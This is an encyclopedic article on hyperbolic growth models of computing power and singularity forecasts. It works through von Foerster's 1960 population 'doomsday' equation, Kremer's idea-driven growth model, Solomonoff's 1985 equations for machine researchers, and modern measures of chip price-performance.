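# Hyperbolic growth models of computing power and the prediction of a technological singularity

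## Exponential growth, hyperbolic growth and the measures of computing power

Hyperbolic growth models of computing power describe computers improving at an ever-rising percentage rate, so that computing power in the model reaches infinity at a specific date. Computer scientists and economists have used these models to study the possibility of a technological singularity, a predicted period of technical change too fast for people to follow or foresee. The results depend heavily on how strongly current computing power is assumed to contribute to further progress, and on which quantity is used to measure computing power.

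Computers get faster because people work on making them faster. The argument behind the models supposes that computers become able to do this work themselves. Faster computers would then be faster researchers, and cheaper computing would also buy more of them, so research labour (the number of researchers multiplied by their speed) would grow along with computing power. If every doubling of computing power takes the same amount of research labour and also doubles the labour available, each doubling takes half as long as the one before. Ray Solomonoff, an early AI researcher, put a version of this argument into equations in 1985.

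The statistician I. J. Good had already described the general idea in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), where he forecast that ultraintelligent machines will design all later machines. In a passage that Sandberg quotes in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, Good defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human being. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design even better machines, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". Good offered no growth equation. His explosion also comes from machines that think better, whereas the simplest computing models count only the number of researchers and how fast they work.

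### Four kinds of growth

Let x be computing power and t be time. Many of the models reduce to one equation:

dx/dt = k x^p

The left side is the rate at which x grows. The constant k scales this rate, and the growth exponent p determines how strongly x feeds back into its own growth. When p = 0, there is no feedback and x grows linearly, by the same amount every year. When p is between 0 and 1, x grows faster than linearly but slower than exponentially.

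With p = 1, the rate of increase is proportional to x. Dividing both sides by x and integrating gives ln x = kt + constant, or

x = x₀ e^(kt)

where x₀ is the starting level. This is exponential growth. The percentage growth rate is constant, and so is the doubling time, which equals 0.69/k however large x has become. A doubling time of two years corresponds to growth of about 41% a year. The curve is finite at every date.

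With p = 2, dividing by x² and integrating gives −1/x = kt − 1/x₀, which rearranges to

x = x₀ / (1 − k x₀ t)

The solution x = x₀/(1 − k x₀ t) becomes infinite at t = 1/(k x₀), when its denominator reaches zero. This is hyperbolic growth, and mathematicians call the blow-up date a finite-time singularity. With k and x₀ set to 1, the solution is x = 1/(1 − t), which starts at 1 and reaches 2 at t = 1/2, 4 at t = 3/4 and 8 at t = 7/8. These doublings take 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 of a time unit. Because each doubling takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many fit into a total time of 1.

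Doubling times halve exactly only when p = 2. In general, each doubling takes 2^(1−p) times as long as the previous one, or about 71% as long at p = 1.5 and 93% at p = 1.1. For any p above 1, the doubling times form a geometric series with a finite sum, so the model has a blow-up date even if the acceleration looks weak at first.

Double exponential growth, in which the percentage growth rate itself rises exponentially, lies outside this family. Sandberg gives a simple case in a discussion of work by the roboticist Hans Moravec: dx/dt = x(1 + ln x), with the solution x = e^(e^t − 1). The doubling time keeps shrinking, but not quickly enough for infinitely many doublings to fit into a finite time. Between 1999 and 2003, Moravec and others worked out how strong the feedback must be for that to happen.

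The table compares the four curves when all of them start at 1 with the same initial slope.

| Time | Linear | Exponential | Double exponential | Hyperbolic (p = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.9 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.9 | 2.5 | 4.3 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 2.0 | 2.7 | 5.4 | 100 |
| 2 | 3 | 7.4 | 595 | no value |

Halfway to the blow-up date, the double exponential and the hyperbola differ by about 5%. They would be hard to tell apart in noisy historical data, although only the hyperbola reaches infinity at a finite date. A rising growth rate is therefore weak evidence for a hyperbola. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) gives the example of a quantity that grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after. If the pattern continued, the quantity would follow a curve of the form e^(0.05t²), which keeps accelerating but is finite at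 every date.

### What a blow-up date means

At t = 2, the formula 1/(1 − t) gives −1, which is meaningless as an amount of computing power. The model must fail even earlier, before t = 1, because no physical machine can perform infinitely many operations per second. Ord doubts that anyone working in the field expects computing power to become infinite, and thinks researchers typically expect the model to become inaccurate before then. Sandberg compares this to theories of gravity, in which singularities mark the limits of a theory without making it useless elsewhere.

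Kendiukhov (2020), in *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement*, defends the infinity as an approximation that can date a change of regime, even though the model must fail. This argument has some merit because a ceiling on x barely changes the date. On the curve x = 1/(1 − t), a ceiling at a million times the starting level would stop growth only one millionth of a time unit before the blow-up. A limit on the speed of growth would take effect much sooner. If the first doubling takes two years and each later one takes half as long as the one before, the tenth would have to finish in about a day and a half.

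The date is also very sensitive to p. If x is growing at a rate g today, the time left until blow-up is 1/((p − 1)g). A two-year doubling time means a continuous growth rate of about 0.35 a year, which puts blow-up 2.9 years away if p = 2, 5.8 years away if p = 1.5 and 29 years away if p = 1.1. Forecasting the date therefore requires both today's growth rate and p, which describes how growth will respond to levels of computing power that nobody has yet reached.

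### Meanings of "singularity"

The word "singularity" causes much confusion because it has a precise meaning in mathematics and several loose ones elsewhere. In 1958 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with John von Neumann about accelerating technical progress, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race". The remark was about human affairs and involved no equation.

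Sandberg found nine meanings in the later literature:

- accelerating change, whether exponential or faster
- technology that speeds up the development of better technology
- an intelligence explosion in Good's sense
- the emergence of superintelligence, by whatever route
- a prediction horizon, beyond which present knowledge cannot foresee events
- a transition to a new form of organisation, such as machines succeeding humanity
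- a crisis that arises as growing complexity makes society unstable
- the inflexion point of an S-shaped curve, where acceleration turns into slowdown
- infinite progress in a finite time

Definitions of the technological singularity fall into three main groups: accelerating change, a prediction horizon, and an intelligence explosion leading to superintelligence. Only a definition based on infinite progress requires a blow-up date, when growth becomes infinite, and Sandberg knew of few people, if any, who thought such progress plausible. Critics who dismiss the singularity as unphysical because nothing becomes infinite are therefore rejecting a claim that hardly anyone makes. A computer could exceed human intelligence after decades of steady exponential or even linear growth, so a forecast of superintelligence is not evidence of hyperbolic growth.

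Authors define the singularity differently. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), Vinge treated superhuman intellect as its essence and noted that von Neumann still seemed to be thinking of normal progress. In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers took Good's intelligence explosion as the core sense, "whether or not this intelligence explosion goes along with a speed explosion" and whether or not it goes to infinity. Kendiukhov separates a weak singularity, in which machine intelligence exceeds human intelligence, from a strong one, in which it approaches infinity in finite time. Economists use a more exact pair of terms, which Trammell and Korinek explain in *Economic growth under transformative AI*. In a "Type I growth explosion", the growth rate rises without bound over time, while in a "Type II" explosion, output becomes infinite at a finite date. Double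 exponential growth belongs to Type I and hyperbolic growth to Type II.

### What "computing power" measures

Strictly, computing power is the number of operations per second, measured per chip, per dollar or for the whole world. Writers often use transistors per chip or clock speed instead, although neither counts operations.

Moore's law concerns the number of transistors per chip. It originated in an economic argument in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (Moore, 1965). Putting more components on a chip lowers the cost of each one, until defects spoil so many chips that the cost rises again. In 1965 the cost per component was lowest at about 50 components per chip. That number had been doubling roughly every year, and Moore extrapolated it to 65,000 by 1975.

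Ten years later, Moore (1975), in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, broke the increase since 1959 into its causes. Larger chips accounted for a factor of about 20, finer lines for about 32, and clever design for the remaining factor of about 100. Moore expected design to stop contributing soon, so he lowered his forecast to a doubling every two years by the end of the decade. Mollick (2006) points out that Moore's reasoning relied on a type of memory chip that then failed commercially, so the slowdown came sooner than forecast, although the new rate proved right. Mollick sees Moore's law as a succession of laws that people revised as the industry changed. In one popular version, chip performance doubles every eighteen months. Intel's *Press Kit* gives the standard modern definition, in which the number of transistors on a chip doubles every two years with minimal rise in cost.

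That definition does not include speed. For decades, processors got faster as transistors shrank, because a smaller transistor can switch faster and because engineers followed a recipe from Robert Dennard of IBM for shrinking transistors while keeping the electric fields inside them constant. The Shape of Code's blog post *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026) dates the end of this pattern to 2007 and a slowdown in the shrinking of transistors to around 2014. Clock speed, the number of cycles a processor completes per second, stopped rising in 2007 while transistors kept getting smaller, so progress measured by clock speed stopped being exponential that year.

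Price-performance is the computing power that a dollar buys, after adjusting for inflation. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) counts operations on 32-bit numbers, whereas *Chip performance per dollar*, from the research group Epoch AI, weights each operation by the number of bits it handles. Epoch AI divides the combined performance of all the AI chips sold in a quarter by the money spent on them. On this measure, price-performance has grown by 49% a year since 2023, doubling every 1.7 years (90% confidence interval: 1.4 to 2.3 years). It barely grew until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to a new generation of Nvidia chips. These figures use peak performance from specification sheets, which can differ substantially from performance on real workloads. Performance per chip has risen much faster than performance per dollar. Nvidia's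 GB300 performs about 200 times as well as the company's P100 of 2016 but costs about 5.5 times as much, so a dollar buys about 37 times as much performance.

The world total grows faster still, because buyers spend more each year. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* puts the cumulative stock of AI computing power at more than 15 million times that of one Nvidia H100, a standard AI chip. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that this stock tripled in 2025. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that new capacity sold per quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. If price-performance contributes a factor of about 1.5 to that growth, increased spending must supply most of the remaining factor of about 1.7. This matters for the feedback argument because machine researchers who design better chips act directly on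 price-performance, while the extra spending depends on investors and customers.

A worked example from Kendiukhov shows how much the choice of measure can change a predicted date. Let A be the level of machine intelligence, starting at 1, and let human intelligence be 100 on the same scale. While people do the engineering, A grows exponentially. When A reaches 100, machines take over the engineering, and the equation becomes dA/dt = kA². Kendiukhov measures A by processor performance and assumes that it doubles every eighteen months in the exponential phase. That phase then lasts about 10 years and the hyperbolic phase 2.2 years, which puts the singularity about 12 years after the start. The table repeats the calculation, changing only the doubling time.

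| Measure of progress | Doubling time | Years to blow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors per chip (Moore's law) | 2 years | 16 |
| AI chip performance per dollar, since 2023 | 1.7 years | 14 |
| Chip performance, in the popular version of Moore's law | 1.5 years | 12 |
| New AI computing capacity worldwide, since 2024 | 9 months | 6 |
| Clock speed, since 2007 | no growth | never |

The comparison is rough, since a human level of 100 would mean different things on these scales. Kendiukhov offers the calculation only as an illustration, and the human level is its weakest input. Published estimates of the brain's computing power range from 3 × 10^13 to 10^25 operations per second, and the value of 100 comes from dividing the median estimate, 10^19, by the 10^17 of a supercomputer. With the highest estimate, the wait grows from 12 years to 42. With the lowest, the supercomputer was already more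 powerful than the brain when Kendiukhov wrote, and the hyperbolic phase should have begun before 2020.

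## 1960: the population equation that reached infinity in November 2026

The most famous hyperbolic forecast is about world population. Its main author was Heinz von Foerster, a physicist at the University of Illinois who worked in cybernetics, the study of systems that regulate themselves. In *Doomsday* (1960), von Foerster, Mora and Amiot calculated that world population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026 if it kept growing as it had for two thousand years.

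### The equation and its date

The paper starts from ordinary population growth, dN/dt = aN, where N is the number of people and a is the birth rate minus the death rate. Under ideal conditions, a is constant and the population grows exponentially. In most species, crowding causes hunger and attracts predators, so biologists usually assume that a falls as N rises. This gives a logistic curve, which levels off and describes fruit flies in milk bottles reasonably well.

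For people, von Foerster and colleagues proposed the opposite. Animals that communicate poorly compete with one another. People can form coalitions, and a closely linked population behaves like a single player in a game against nature. The more people join, the better the coalition becomes at removing dangers and improving living conditions. Hart (2026), in *News just in*, explains the contrast with bacteria more simply: people can think. The authors therefore let a rise with N:

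a = a₀ N^(1/k)

Here a₀ and k are constants to estimate from data. Substituting this into the growth equation gives

dN/dt = a₀ N^(1 + 1/k)

so the growth exponent p equals 1 + 1/k. Any positive k makes p greater than 1. The assumption alone therefore guarantees a blow-up, and the data only settle when it happens.

The authors collected 24 estimates of world population reaching back to the time of Christ, after discarding figures that seemed to be copies of one another. They then chose the constants that minimised the squared gaps between curve and data. With t as the calendar year, the result was

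N = 1.79 × 10^11 / (2026.87 − t)^0.990

The value of k was 0.990 ± 0.009, which makes p about 2.01. On this curve, each doubling takes almost exactly half as long as the one before. The historical estimates typically lay within about 7% of the curve.

On this curve, the doubling time is always about half the time left before the population reaches infinity, so in 1960 it was about 34 years. Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, puts it at five years by 2016 and six months by the end of 2025. Human pregnancy lasts nine months, so the equation had to fail before its final year, regardless of food or land supplies.

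The paper presents the date as remarkably stable, claiming that Charlemagne could have predicted it to within 300 years from the population evidence of his time, and Napoleon to within 30. It also runs the curve backwards for fun, which places the first human being about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed.

The exact day was a joke, as November 13 was von Foerster's birthday, the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026) in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*. The fitted date of 2026.87 had an error of ±5.50 years, a range from 2021 to 2032. Even taken literally, two decimal places only narrow the date to about four days in mid-November. The year was also less certain than the quoted error suggests, because a curve with k = 1.17 and a blow-up around 2100 fits reasonably well too, according to *End of the world in 2026?*.

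### More people, more ideas

The coalition argument does not specify how a larger population improves its own conditions. The economist Michael Kremer made the mechanism explicit in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993): more people have more ideas, and better ideas allow the land to support more people.

The simplest version needs two assumptions. The first comes from Thomas Malthus, who held that population expands until income per person falls back to subsistence. Let A be the level of technology and let output be A N^α, where α is below 1 because each extra worker on the same land adds less than the previous one. Income per person is then A N^(α−1). Holding it at a subsistence level y gives

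N = (A/y)^(1/(1−α))

and population rises whenever technology does.

The second assumption is that each person is equally likely to have a useful idea, and that everyone can use an idea once somebody has had it. A population twice as large then improves its technology twice as fast in percentage terms:

(1/A) dA/dt = gN

where g measures how inventive people are. The first equation makes population grow 1/(1−α) times as fast as technology, again in percentage terms. Combining the two gives

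dN/dt = [g/(1−α)] N²

This is hyperbolic growth with p = 2, very close to the 2.01 that von Foerster and colleagues had found by fitting a curve. Later computing models also use the second assumption, that progress speeds up with the number of thinkers, but replace births with the manufacture of computers. The weak point of both the derivation and these later models is the assumption that a given number of thinkers will raise technology by the same percentage however advanced it already is.

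According to TechSpot's *A 1960 paper said human population would go infinite next month* (2026), Kremer's model could help explain the broad pattern of population over roughly a million years. Kremer also compared regions that rising seas had separated at the end of the last ice age. By about 1500, the largest region (Europe, Asia and Africa together) had the densest population and the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, Australia and then Tasmania. This comparison is better evidence for the mechanism than the fit of a single curve, because the regions developed separately. However, there are very few regions, and they differed in more than size.

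TechSpot notes that the early population figures rest on sparse archaeology and on assumptions about technology and land use, so a model linking technology to population may partly reproduce what the estimators assumed. Adding United Nations figures up to 2023 weakens the association between a large population and fast growth. These figures cover a tiny part of the timeline but strongly influence the result because they include the largest populations on record.

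### How the forecast failed

The table compares the fitted equation with rounded figures for the actual population.

| Year | Equation (billions) | Actual (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1800 | 0.8 | 1 |
| 1925 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3 |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4 |
| 2022 (November) | 45 | 8 |
| 2026 (January) | 205 | 8.3 |

For about three decades the forecast was fairly accurate, if anything too low. TechSpot reports that conventional demographic forecasts repeatedly underestimated growth in the 1960s and 1970s, while the hyperbola came closer. Willms writes in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that population was still above the equation's figure in 1994, halfway to the predicted date. The historian Alan MacEachern puts the turning point around 1993 in Mapping Ignorance's *Friday 13 November 2026 will be doomsday* (2026).

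The growth rate had left the curve well before that. Do the Math's *Watching Population Bomb* (2024) puts population growth at 1.8% a year around 1988, 1.25% in 2005 and about 0.85% more recently. The equation required about 2.5% in 1988 and 4.5% in 2005. Total population still stayed close to the forecast for years, because it had started above the curve and because a total responds slowly to a drop in its growth rate. According to TechSpot, the link between population size and growth weakened in the mid-1960s, only a few years after the paper appeared. A quantity's percentage growth rate is therefore a better test of hyperbolic growth than its level, which can stay close to the forecast long after the mechanism has stopped working.

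The world's population fell behind the equation because birth rates declined. The average number of children per woman worldwide fell from 5.3 in 1963 to 2.2 in 2023. On 13 November 2026 the world had about 8.3 billion people, the number the equation gave for 2004. Governments in many countries now worry about too few births (DeGeurin, 2026, *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026*).

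Cohen said in the interview with Gibbs that von Foerster did not allow for people choosing to have fewer children. The equation does leave this out, but the paper ends by discussing birth control. Von Foerster and colleagues proposed a "peoplo-stat", a control mechanism that would hold world population constant as a thermostat holds a temperature. They calculated that it would have to cut the birth rate to about half its 1960 level, or just over two children per family, and expected this to be extraordinarily difficult. The birth rate fell without a worldwide control mechanism, and Mapping Ignorance reports that it is now slightly below half its 1960 level.

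### Whether the authors believed it

As the date approached, researchers disputed what the paper had meant. Javier Birchenall reassessed its early success and eventual failure in *Science* in 2026. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, replied that Birchenall had missed the joke. Rocha, who knew von Foerster and had discussed the paper with him, holds that von Foerster and his coauthors expected something to limit growth. On this account, they exaggerated to show that extrapolation fails for systems that adapt, and to urge people to act on population growth before finite resources curbed it.

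Archival work partly supports this. MacEachern (2026), in *Dr. Doom and the Housewife*, notes that von Foerster had trained as a magician, and sees the article as a cybernetic argument that humanity should deliberately regulate itself. But in public von Foerster always treated the article as serious. When critics wrote to *Science*, the replies defended it vigorously, and one needed hasty revision after the editors explained that the letter it attacked was itself a joke.

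The paper's subtitle makes the forecast conditional on past growth continuing, so Rocha is surely right that nobody expected an infinite population. The claim about extrapolation is harder to find in the text. The authors argued from two thousand years of data that technology had always kept up with population, and concluded "with considerable confidence" that it would do so for at least three more generations. Food production has broadly kept pace so far, so that part of the extrapolation has held up much better than the part about births. Time's 1960 report, *Doomsday in 2026 A.D.*, listed the conditions behind the forecast: no large-scale disaster such as nuclear war, a cooperative world society, an unlimited food supply, and population growth that kept accelerating.

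### Rival readings of long-run growth

Economic output has a similar history of acceleration, and economists disagree about its shape. Robin Hanson's *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000) describes it as a series of steps, in which the world economy grows exponentially for a long time, then switches fairly abruptly to exponential growth with a much shorter doubling time. The paper identifies three modes of growth, hunting, farming and industry, each about a hundred times faster than the one before. A smooth hyperbola would fit these steps fairly well, but the date at which it reaches infinity would mean nothing, because growth within each mode is only exponential.

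Growth in steps can still support a forecast of dramatic change. In *Singularity*, Hanson (1998) discusses an extrapolation in which, within a few decades, the economy starts doubling about every two years. He called this the strongest case for something like a singularity, but warned that it lacked a theoretical model and left a lot of uncertainty. Predicting when another transition will happen is close to guesswork because there have been so few.

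In *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), David Roodman fitted a hyperbolic model with random shocks to estimates of world output since 10,000 BCE, and obtained a median blow-up date of 2047. The shocks improve on the 1960 method because they represent wars, plagues and lucky inventions as part of the process and give a range of possible dates. But the model still has the problem that ended the population forecast, because it assumes that one mechanism has operated throughout. World output has not accelerated in recent decades the way it would on a curve that reaches infinity in 2047.

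Kremer's mechanism could explain that. For most of history, extra output fed extra people, and some of those people had ideas that raised output again. Once families began to have fewer children as they grew richer, extra output raised incomes but no longer led to a matching increase in the number of people with new ideas. Industrial machines made each worker more productive but did not increase the number of people looking for improvements. Countries could train a larger share of their people as researchers, which helped for a time, but that share cannot exceed 100%.

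AI could restore the feedback loop that drove population growth before the 1960s. If computers can do research, wealth can buy researchers directly, without waiting for people to be born and educated. More output would pay for more machine researchers, whose discoveries would raise output further. Hanson sketched part of this in 1998, suggesting that the growth of the labour force limits economic growth and that AI, or computer emulations of human brains, would remove the limit. He expected the economy then to grow at about the rate at which computer hardware improves. If that rate is steady, the result would be another exponential mode. Growth would become hyperbolic only if the machines also sped up the improvement of hardware.

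Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, accept that an explosion in AI capabilities is already happening, but consider economic growth above 10% a year extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They regard 4–5% as a more reasonable baseline, because AI will affect output with long and variable lags. Their objection applies most directly to forecasts of exploding world output, like Roodman's. A feedback loop confined to the computer industry, in which machines design better machines, could run for some time before it appeared in national accounts.

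## 1985: Solomonoff's equations for computers that do computer science

In *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, Solomonoff (1985) modelled a feedback loop entirely within computing. Computer scientists make computing cheaper, and once machines can do computer science, the same money buys more of these machine scientists as computing gets cheaper. The loop resembles Kremer's, with new machines in place of births.

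Ray Solomonoff attended the 1956 summer meeting at Dartmouth College that gave artificial intelligence its name. According to the obituary *Raymond J. Solomonoff 1926-2009*, his greatest contribution was algorithmic information theory, which measures the complexity of data by the length of the shortest program that reproduces them. The 1985 paper is a five-page essay on the social effects of AI, and the equations are a small part of it.

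### Seven milestones

| Milestone | Description | Estimated date |
|---|---|---|
| A | The modern phase of AI begins at Dartmouth | 1956 |
| B | A general theory of problem solving | 1 to 50 years after 1985, most likely 2 to 25 |
| C | A machine that can usefully work on improving itself | 5 to 10 years after B |
| D | A machine that can read almost any English text and absorb its content | 5 to 10 years after B |
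| E | Problem-solving ability near a human's, in fields such as mathematics and science | A few years after C and D |
| F | Capacity near that of the whole computer science community | About 10 years after E |
| G | Capacity many times that of the community | From the equations |

Solomonoff regarded milestone B as the bottleneck. Few people were working on general theories, and the commercial success of expert systems, which depend on knowledge of many facts in one field, was drawing graduate students into industry. If B came in 2010, the late end of the likely range, milestone E would follow in the early 2020s.

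After E, progress depends partly on money. Training the first machine would be very expensive, but the second would cost little more than its hardware, because the first machine's memory can be copied to it quickly. Solomonoff thought that at most several thousand creative scientists and engineers produced the progress in computer science, so ten thousand copies would roughly match them. Building the copies should take little more than ten years, since prices would keep falling and the early copies would help build the later ones.

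### The two equations

Let c be the size of the computer science community, counting both people and machines, and let x be price-performance. Both equal 1 at the start. R is annual spending on artificial researchers, scaled so that at the starting price, R = 1 would buy as much capacity in one year as the entire human community has. The number of human researchers stays constant, as Sandberg notes, so all growth in c comes from machines.

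The community grows at a rate equal to the money spent times what each dollar buys:

dc/dt = R x

Price-performance improves at a percentage rate proportional to the size of the community:

d(ln x)/dt = A c

Solomonoff assumed that the community at its original size would halve the cost of computing every four years, which makes A equal to (ln 2)/4, or 0.1733 per year. A community twice as large would halve the cost in two years.

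Neither equation reaches infinity by itself. With x fixed at 1, the first gives a straight line, c = 1 + Rt, and with c fixed at 1, the second gives an exponential, x = e^(At). Putting that exponential into the first equation makes c grow exponentially too, but c stays finite at every date. The two quantities reach infinity at a finite date only if the larger community also speeds up the fall in prices.

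To combine the equations, write the second as dx/dt = A c x and divide the first by it. The x cancels, which leaves

dc/dx = R / (A c)

Rearranging gives A c dc = R dx. Integrating both sides from the starting values c = 1 and x = 1 gives

A(c² − 1)/2 = R(x − 1)

so R x = A(c² − 1)/2 + R. Since R x is the growth rate of the community,

dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R

At the start, the squared term is zero and the community grows at rate R. Any positive R therefore pushes c above 1, after which the squared term grows and eventually dominates. The growth exponent approaches 2, much as in the 1960 population equation. As a result, c reaches infinity at a finite date no matter how small the budget is.

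The date has an exact formula. When R is above A/2 (about 0.087), let s = √(2R/A − 1). The time to blow-up is then

T = 2 arctan(s) / (A s)

For smaller budgets, let m = √(1 − 2R/A), and the formula becomes

T = ln[(1 + m)/(1 − m)] / (A m)

These give slightly shorter times than the paper prints.

| R | Years to blow-up, from the formula | Years printed in 1985 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.52 | 4.62 |
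| 0.1 | 11.00 | 11.11 |
| 0.01 | 21.38 | 21.51 |

Sandberg repeats the printed figures. All three are too long by about 0.1 years, an error that doesn't affect the argument and could have come from solving the equation on a computer in small time steps. More importantly, the budget has only a weak effect. Cutting R from 1 to 0.01 delays the infinity point by only 17 years, and at very low budgets each further tenfold cut adds about 13 years, which is how long prices take to fall tenfold at the original rate. In the model, a society that spends little can wait for computers to get cheaper, because the human community keeps halving their cost every four years for as long as necessary.

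The next table covers the case R = 0.1. Its last column shows how large the community would be if x kept doubling every four years regardless of c.

| Years | Community (c) | Price-performance (x) | Current doubling time of x | Community without feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 4 years | 1 |
| 4 | 1.6 | 2.4 | 2.5 years | 1.6 |
| 8 | 3.8 | 13 | 1 year | 2.7 |
| 10 | 12 | 116 | 4 months | 3.7 |
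| 10.9 | 118 | 12,000 | 12 days | 4.2 |

For the first four years the feedback makes almost no visible difference. The community takes 9.8 years to grow tenfold, about one more year to reach a hundred times its original size, and six weeks after that to become infinite. During that one year, price-performance has to improve about a hundredfold. The equations allow this because a larger community lowers prices immediately, with no delay for designing chips or building factories.

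The equations also leave out simpler factors, such as machines wearing out. Adding a constant rate of wear would only postpone the blow-up, because the squared term would eventually exceed the losses.

Ord notes that Solomonoff's step from cheaper computing to more research labour anticipated a similar step in recent models of AI research, which multiply the computing power devoted to research by the efficiency of the AI running on it. Ord also credits Solomonoff with a simpler argument that successive doublings of computing speed take two years, one year, six months and so on. In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, Hutter (2012) calls this "Solomonoff's law", but illustrates it with a passage that Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in 1996.

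The 1985 text does not contain the series. It has only one halving, from four years to two, when the artificial community becomes as large as the human one. The equations imply a slower acceleration in price-performance than the series does, because new machines get cheaper but old ones don't get faster. Late in the process x grows in proportion to c², so doubling x multiplies c by only 1.41, and each doubling of x takes about 71% as long as the one before. Chalmers attributes the "speed explosion" to Solomonoff and mentions in a footnote that the paper also discusses a "population explosion" of artificial researchers, a term that fits the equations better.

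### From 1985 to an infinity point in 2036

To date the blow-up, Solomonoff had to estimate when t = 0 in his equations would fall. He guessed that hardware with the computing power of a human brain cost about $10 million in 1985, so ten thousand such machines would have cost $100 billion. With costs halving every four years, a thousandfold reduction takes about 40 years, so the same machines would cost $100 million in 2025, which he took as t = 0. Spending $10 million a year from then on would buy a tenth of a community annually at the starting price, so R = 0.1, and the "infinity point" would follow about 11 years later, in 2036.

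Cheap hardware alone cannot start the process, because the machines also need software that can do computer science. *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (Shulman and Sandberg, 2010) cites Solomonoff among several authors who argued that cheap hardware would come first and that software of human ability would probably follow within two decades. Solomonoff's essay is more cautious about software. It dates milestone E from the discovery of a general theory, which might take one to fifty years. It does not derive that discovery from the price of hardware, so computers could become cheap before the theory is found.

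Solomonoff did not expect an infinite community in 2036. He wrote that infinities in science usually indicate that the equations break down as one approaches them. He conceded that "infinity is a bit high" but thought growth by a factor of at least 100 very likely within the 11 years, which would achieve milestone G. This estimate was less cautious than it sounds, because the curve for R = 0.1 reaches a factor of 100 only six weeks before infinity. If the equations failed a year before infinity, the community would be about 12 times its original size.

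A community 100 times as large might do a century of science in a year. Solomonoff asked readers to imagine relativity, cars, aircraft, quantum mechanics, space travel, nuclear power, lasers and digital computers all arriving within twelve months. He hoped machines could explain each new technology to people, and thought people would be foolish to use one that nobody could explain to them.

Solomonoff worried most about the assumption that the cost of computing would keep falling exponentially. The fall had depended on radically new technologies, from vacuum tubes to transistors to integrated circuits of increasing scale. Several technologies then in prospect seemed adequate for a few more orders of magnitude. Beyond that, he wrote, "we only have a faith based on performance of the past". His model requires a thousandfold improvement over 40 years to reach t = 0, then a further improvement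 of about 8,700-fold in less than 11 years for the community to grow a hundredfold.

In afterthoughts to the paper, Solomonoff revised two of the inputs. The hardware for one human-equivalent machine might cost 3 to 10 times as much as he had estimated, which would postpone the start by 6 to 13 years, given a four-year halving time. But he also thought he had overestimated the size of machine needed to match the computer science community, by at least as large a factor and probably by much more.

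Solomonoff argued that good communication makes scientists far more productive together than apart. People communicate largely through speech, which carries little information and gives them poor access to one another's non-verbal ideas. The parts of one large machine could share everything they know in full detail, so the machine's scientific output should grow much more than proportionally to its capacity. If this is right, the second equation should contain c raised to a power above 1, and the explosion would come sooner. Economic models now usually assume the opposite. In the version Ord describes, doubling the number of researchers working at the same time less than doubles their output, because they duplicate one another's work and have to coordinate. Solomonoff gave a reason to expect less of this loss among machines, but no measurement of it.

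### The forecast in 2026

Many of the essay's qualitative judgements have held up. Solomonoff recommended letting a machine learn English from examples, because programming in every nuance would be too much work, and today's language models learn from text. He expected large parallel computers to be the cheapest way to match the brain, and AI now runs on them. Copying a trained model also costs far less than training it.

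The milestones did not arrive in the expected order. In *Diverse Consequences of Algorithmic Probability* (2011), Özkural counted Solomonoff's theory of induction and Leonid Levin's search method as milestone B, but listed the understanding of English as not yet realised. Language models have since reached that milestone. Milestone C is well under way. Ord lists AI systems that have found better methods for training neural networks, helped write the code of new AI systems and run experiments to improve them. None of this required researchers to agree on a general theory of intelligence, and Ord observes that they still do not agree on what intelligence is, so B looks much less like a bottleneck than it did in 1985. Machines have also reached milestone E in mathematics and much of programming. Ord is less sure about fields where answers are hard to rate clearly, since much recent progress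 came from training on problems whose answers a computer can check.

The hardware forecast is harder to judge because estimates of the brain's computing power vary widely. The forecast implied that computing power equal to a brain's would cost about $10,000 in 2025. Hutter gives 10^15 to 10^16 operations per second for the brain. One Nvidia H100 chip reaches about 10^15 at reduced numerical precision and costs a few times $10,000, so on the lower figure the forecast was good for one made 40 years ahead. But Kendiukhov cites estimates of up to 10^25, and matching a brain at that level would take several hundred times the world's stock of AI chips, if Epoch AI's figure of about 15 million H100s is right. Özkural instead estimated the date by asking when computers would match the brain's energy efficiency. Nvidia's projections gave 2023 and a slower historical trend gave 2026, both close to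 the date forecast in 1985.

The four-year halving time was too pessimistic for AI chips, whose performance per dollar has doubled every 1.7 years since 2023. Using 1.7 years in the equations, with R still at 0.1, shortens the time to infinity from 11 years to about 6. However, the second equation links the speed of progress to the number of researchers, and that link has not held. According to Ord, Moore's law has needed increasing amounts of labour and capital to continue. In the 1985 model, a growing community should have made the doublings come faster, but in practice much of the extra work went into maintaining the pace.

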